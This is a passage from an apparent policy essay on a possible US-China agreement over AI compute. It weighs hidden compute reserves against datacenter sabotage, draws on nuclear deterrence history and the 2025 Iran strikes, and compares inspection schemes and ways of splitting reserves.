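China might also rebuild faster than the United States. The same critique lists fields in which China outproduces the United States, including power plants, transformers, industrial robots and older types of semiconductor. If China doubled its compute every six months after the collapse and the United States doubled its compute every year, China would catch up in about three years and four months. An American government that foresaw this would be under pressure to use its lead before losing it. Powell and Fearon connect this kind of shift in power with preventive war.

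China would see the American reserve as the most important target. If both sides expect to lose their datacenters, destroying 7.2 units in the reserve would turn a tenfold American lead into equality. China would gain nothing more by destroying the 35 operating units, since MACD would remove them anyway.

China could even attack only the reserve. No customer would lose service, and the United States would still have 35.8 units against China's 20.8, but the United States would have almost nothing to fall back on. If it retaliated by destroying China's datacenters, it would lose its own and the two countries would end up level, so it might accept the loss instead. An agreement should therefore count damage to a reserve as a serious breach, even when it doesn't affect daily life. The owner would need to inspect its reserve often enough to notice such an attack, particularly if the attacker used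 software or a saboteur.

Reserves also conflict with MAIM, the form of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base on how easily one state can sabotage another's AI project. A state that buried a large part of its compute would make sabotage harder, and its rivals might take the digging as preparation for a bid for dominance. They would have some reason to attack before the work was finished. Under an agreement, the parties could at least settle the size of the reserves in advance and build them at the same time.

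### What nuclear planners learned about surviving an attack

Strategists faced a similar problem in the 1950s. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, argued that nuclear weapons deter a surprise attack only if enough of them would survive it and still work. Many people had assumed that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. An earlier study led by Wohlstetter had found that American bombers at overseas bases were badly exposed to a Soviet first strike.

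Wohlstetter described a series of obstacles that a retaliating force had to overcome, and failure at any one would make success at the others worthless. The country had to be able to afford the force in peacetime, and the force had to survive the attack. Leaders then had to decide to use it and get the order through. The bombers or missiles had to reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences and destroy their targets.

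A compute reserve faces similar obstacles. The owner has to keep paying for idle chips, the chips have to survive, and the order to start them has to reach the staff. The staff then need power, cooling and weights, and the reserve has to run long enough to produce something useful. If each of these five steps had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the reserve would work about 33 percent of the time, just above the 27 percent needed to deter the rival in the bargaining example.

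In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling examined which weapons tempt a government to attack first. A missile that can destroy the other side's missiles gives both governments a reason to strike early, while one that can hit only cities, though horrifying, leaves the other side able to retaliate. Schelling therefore thought that protecting weapons could do more for peace than protecting people. Applied to compute, his argument favours leaving ordinary datacenters exposed while making the reserves and the means of retaliation as safe as possible.

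Schelling also warned that limits on weapons could be too low. If each side has only a few missiles, one may be able to disarm the other with a small hidden stock, but if each has hundreds, a cheat has to hide far more to gain the same advantage. Similarly, a few hidden chips matter much less when both states have large declared compute reserves.

The comparison with nuclear forces has limits. A missile does its job within an hour of launch, but a compute reserve has to keep working for weeks or months. A running datacenter can't hide by moving, as a nuclear submarine does, and it gives off heat and draws power. An attacker that missed the reserve while it was switched off might therefore find it after the owner turned it on. The reserve also reduces what the attacker gains without inflicting any harm. To threaten harm, the victim still needs a way to destroy or shut down the attacker's datacenters.

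### What survived at Iran's buried sites

The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme show how hard it can be to find out what an attack has destroyed. On 22 June, after nine days of Israeli attacks, the United States struck nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, which is deep inside a mountain. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A preliminary American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by only a few months. In July the Pentagon put the delay at up to two years.

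Nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to its enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had monitored the stockpile, estimated in a September 2025 report that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent when the attacks began. Uranium enriched to 60 percent needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. On the first day of the Israeli attacks, Iran had told the agency that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear materials. It then restricted inspections, and in November the agency reported that it still could not verify the stockpile.

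The United States had the most powerful conventional bombs, control of the air and years of inspection records, but it still couldn't determine whether the uranium was buried under rubble, intact in a tunnel or somewhere else. An attacker would probably know even less about a reserve of chips on a great power's territory, where its aircraft might not get through and inspectors would leave as soon as the fighting began.

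Before a strike, this uncertainty helps the owner, because the attacker has to allow for the chance that the reserve will survive. Afterwards, it can make a settlement harder. An owner whose reserve had survived would demand better terms, but an owner whose reserve had been destroyed would have strong reason to claim it had survived and demand the same terms. If the attacker didn't believe the claim, it might bomb the suspected sites again or hold out for terms the owner would never accept.

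Uncertainty about its missing uranium didn't keep Iran safe, either. American and Israeli forces attacked it again in early 2026, though they also had other motives. Chips would be easier to account for in one respect, because their owner has to connect them to power to use them and they lose value as better chips appear, while uranium can sit in a sealed tunnel for decades and keep its value.

### Counting chips without giving away where they are

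An agreement that allows reserves has to limit their size, or a state could store enough chips to break out of the agreement while claiming they were insurance. MIRI's draft treaty includes stored chips in its register, which makes cheating difficult but reveals the location of every reserve to a potential attacker. Plan A's audits, as Astral Codex Ten describes them, would presumably cover cold storage as well. A state can still protect an inspected reserve by keeping it underground, but can no longer hide it from the rival.

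Inspectors could instead count the chips before a state hides them. Suppose the state packs 100,000 chips into 1,000 containers. Inspectors check the contents, apply seals that show any tampering, and watch the containers leave. The state then stores them wherever it likes. Every few months, the inspectors pick 60 container numbers at random, and the state has to bring those containers to an agreed place within a few days. If it had opened or diverted 50 of the 1,000, the inspectors would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. The state would have to make sure that nobody followed the trucks back to the storage sites.

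This method would detect a state that took chips out of its reserve, but not one that had never declared some of its chips. The two governments would still need a reliable count of all the chips in each country. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could make such a count impossible. He thinks Beijing's ability to find chips smuggled into China matters more than Washington's. If the Chinese government doesn't know where those chips are, it can't account for them even when it wants to, and American officials will suspect it has hidden them in a secret project.

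American planners faced a similar problem with the MX missile. In 1979 the Carter administration proposed moving 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. Each missile would have had its own group of 23 shelters, and openings in the roofs would have let Soviet satellites confirm that the other 22 were empty. The scheme was expensive and unpopular in the western states that would have hosted it, and Ronald Reagan cancelled it in 1981. An owner could hide chips in the same way, and the shelters wouldn't have to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion if the owner feared only conventional attack. But the method would protect chips only in storage, because the shelters in use would be easy to pick out once the owner started the chips up.

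A state could also prove that it had a working reserve without revealing the site. Its rival would set a calculation too large for a smaller reserve to finish in time. At half speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁰ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10²³ in an hour. The test would help the victim of an attack show that its reserve had survived. It would do little to enforce a limit, because it shows only the minimum computing power a state has, and a state with twice as many chips could leave half of them off. An ally's datacenters might also have done the calculation.

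The reserve's chips can't depend on the locks that support MACD, because the rival could disable them by withholding continue messages just when the owner needed them. But chips that run without the rival's permission are also ideal for a secret project. A sensible compromise would let the owner start its reserve without permission but ensure that the rival found out. For example, the reserve's seals could alert the rival government if anyone broke them. The owner could also store the servers apart from their power and cooling equipment, so that starting them would take weeks and leave visible signs. A longer delay would give the rival more warning of a breakout, but it would also leave an innocent victim without compute for longer.

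### Choosing how to divide the reserves

The table shows four ways to divide a total reserve of 10 units. Other countries get 1.2 units under the equal and pre-deal splits, and 4.5 if the reserves are split by operating compute. The last column shows the case where China has also hidden 0.5 units from the inspectors.

| Reserves of the United States and China | After an unanswered Chinese strike | After both lose their operating compute | The same, with 0.5 hidden in China |
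|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Equal: 4.4 each | 4.4 and 24.4 | 4.4 and 4.4 | 4.4 and 4.9 |
| In proportion to operating compute: 3.5 and 2 | 3.5 and 22 | 3.5 and 2 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
| In proportion to pre-deal compute: 8 and 0.8 | 8 and 20.8 | 8 and 0.8 | 8 and 1.3 |

An agreement with no reserves would be the simplest to inspect, since any stored chip would be a violation. It would also leave the least compute for an intelligence explosion after a collapse. But it would give the victim of an unanswered strike nothing to fall back on, and it would make hidden chips extremely valuable. Under Plan A, up to 1.5 percent of China's chips might escape the inventory. If China had 8 percent of 200 million H100-equivalents before the deal, it could hide up to 240,000. These would hardly matter beside an American reserve of 160 million, but without reserves they could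 be the only large stock of chips that either country had left.

Equal reserves could never offset an unanswered strike, although they look fair and would be easy to describe in a treaty. However large the reserves were, China would keep its 20 operating units as well as a reserve the same size as America's. Equal reserves would also give China something to gain from a collapse, since it would go from having about 62 percent as much compute as America, counting reserves, to having the same amount.

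If the reserves followed the split of operating compute, a collapse would leave the ratio between the two countries almost unchanged, so neither could expect to overtake or pull further ahead of the other just by causing a collapse. This option seems the most stable of the four in that respect, but it gives the United States less than half the protection of the pre-deal split. The United States would also give up the compute advantage that was supposed to make up for sharing its algorithms.

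The pre-deal split protects the United States best and might be the only one it would sign. But it also gives China the strongest reason to attack the reserve or build a secret one, and it would match the real balance of power less and less. Governments could start with it and adjust the shares each year as China's operating compute grew. Transferring a few containers of chips a year would be a small concession, and in Powell's analysis, small concessions are less likely to cause a war than one large one. But each transfer would weaken the American position in the next round of talks, and a new president could refuse to make one.
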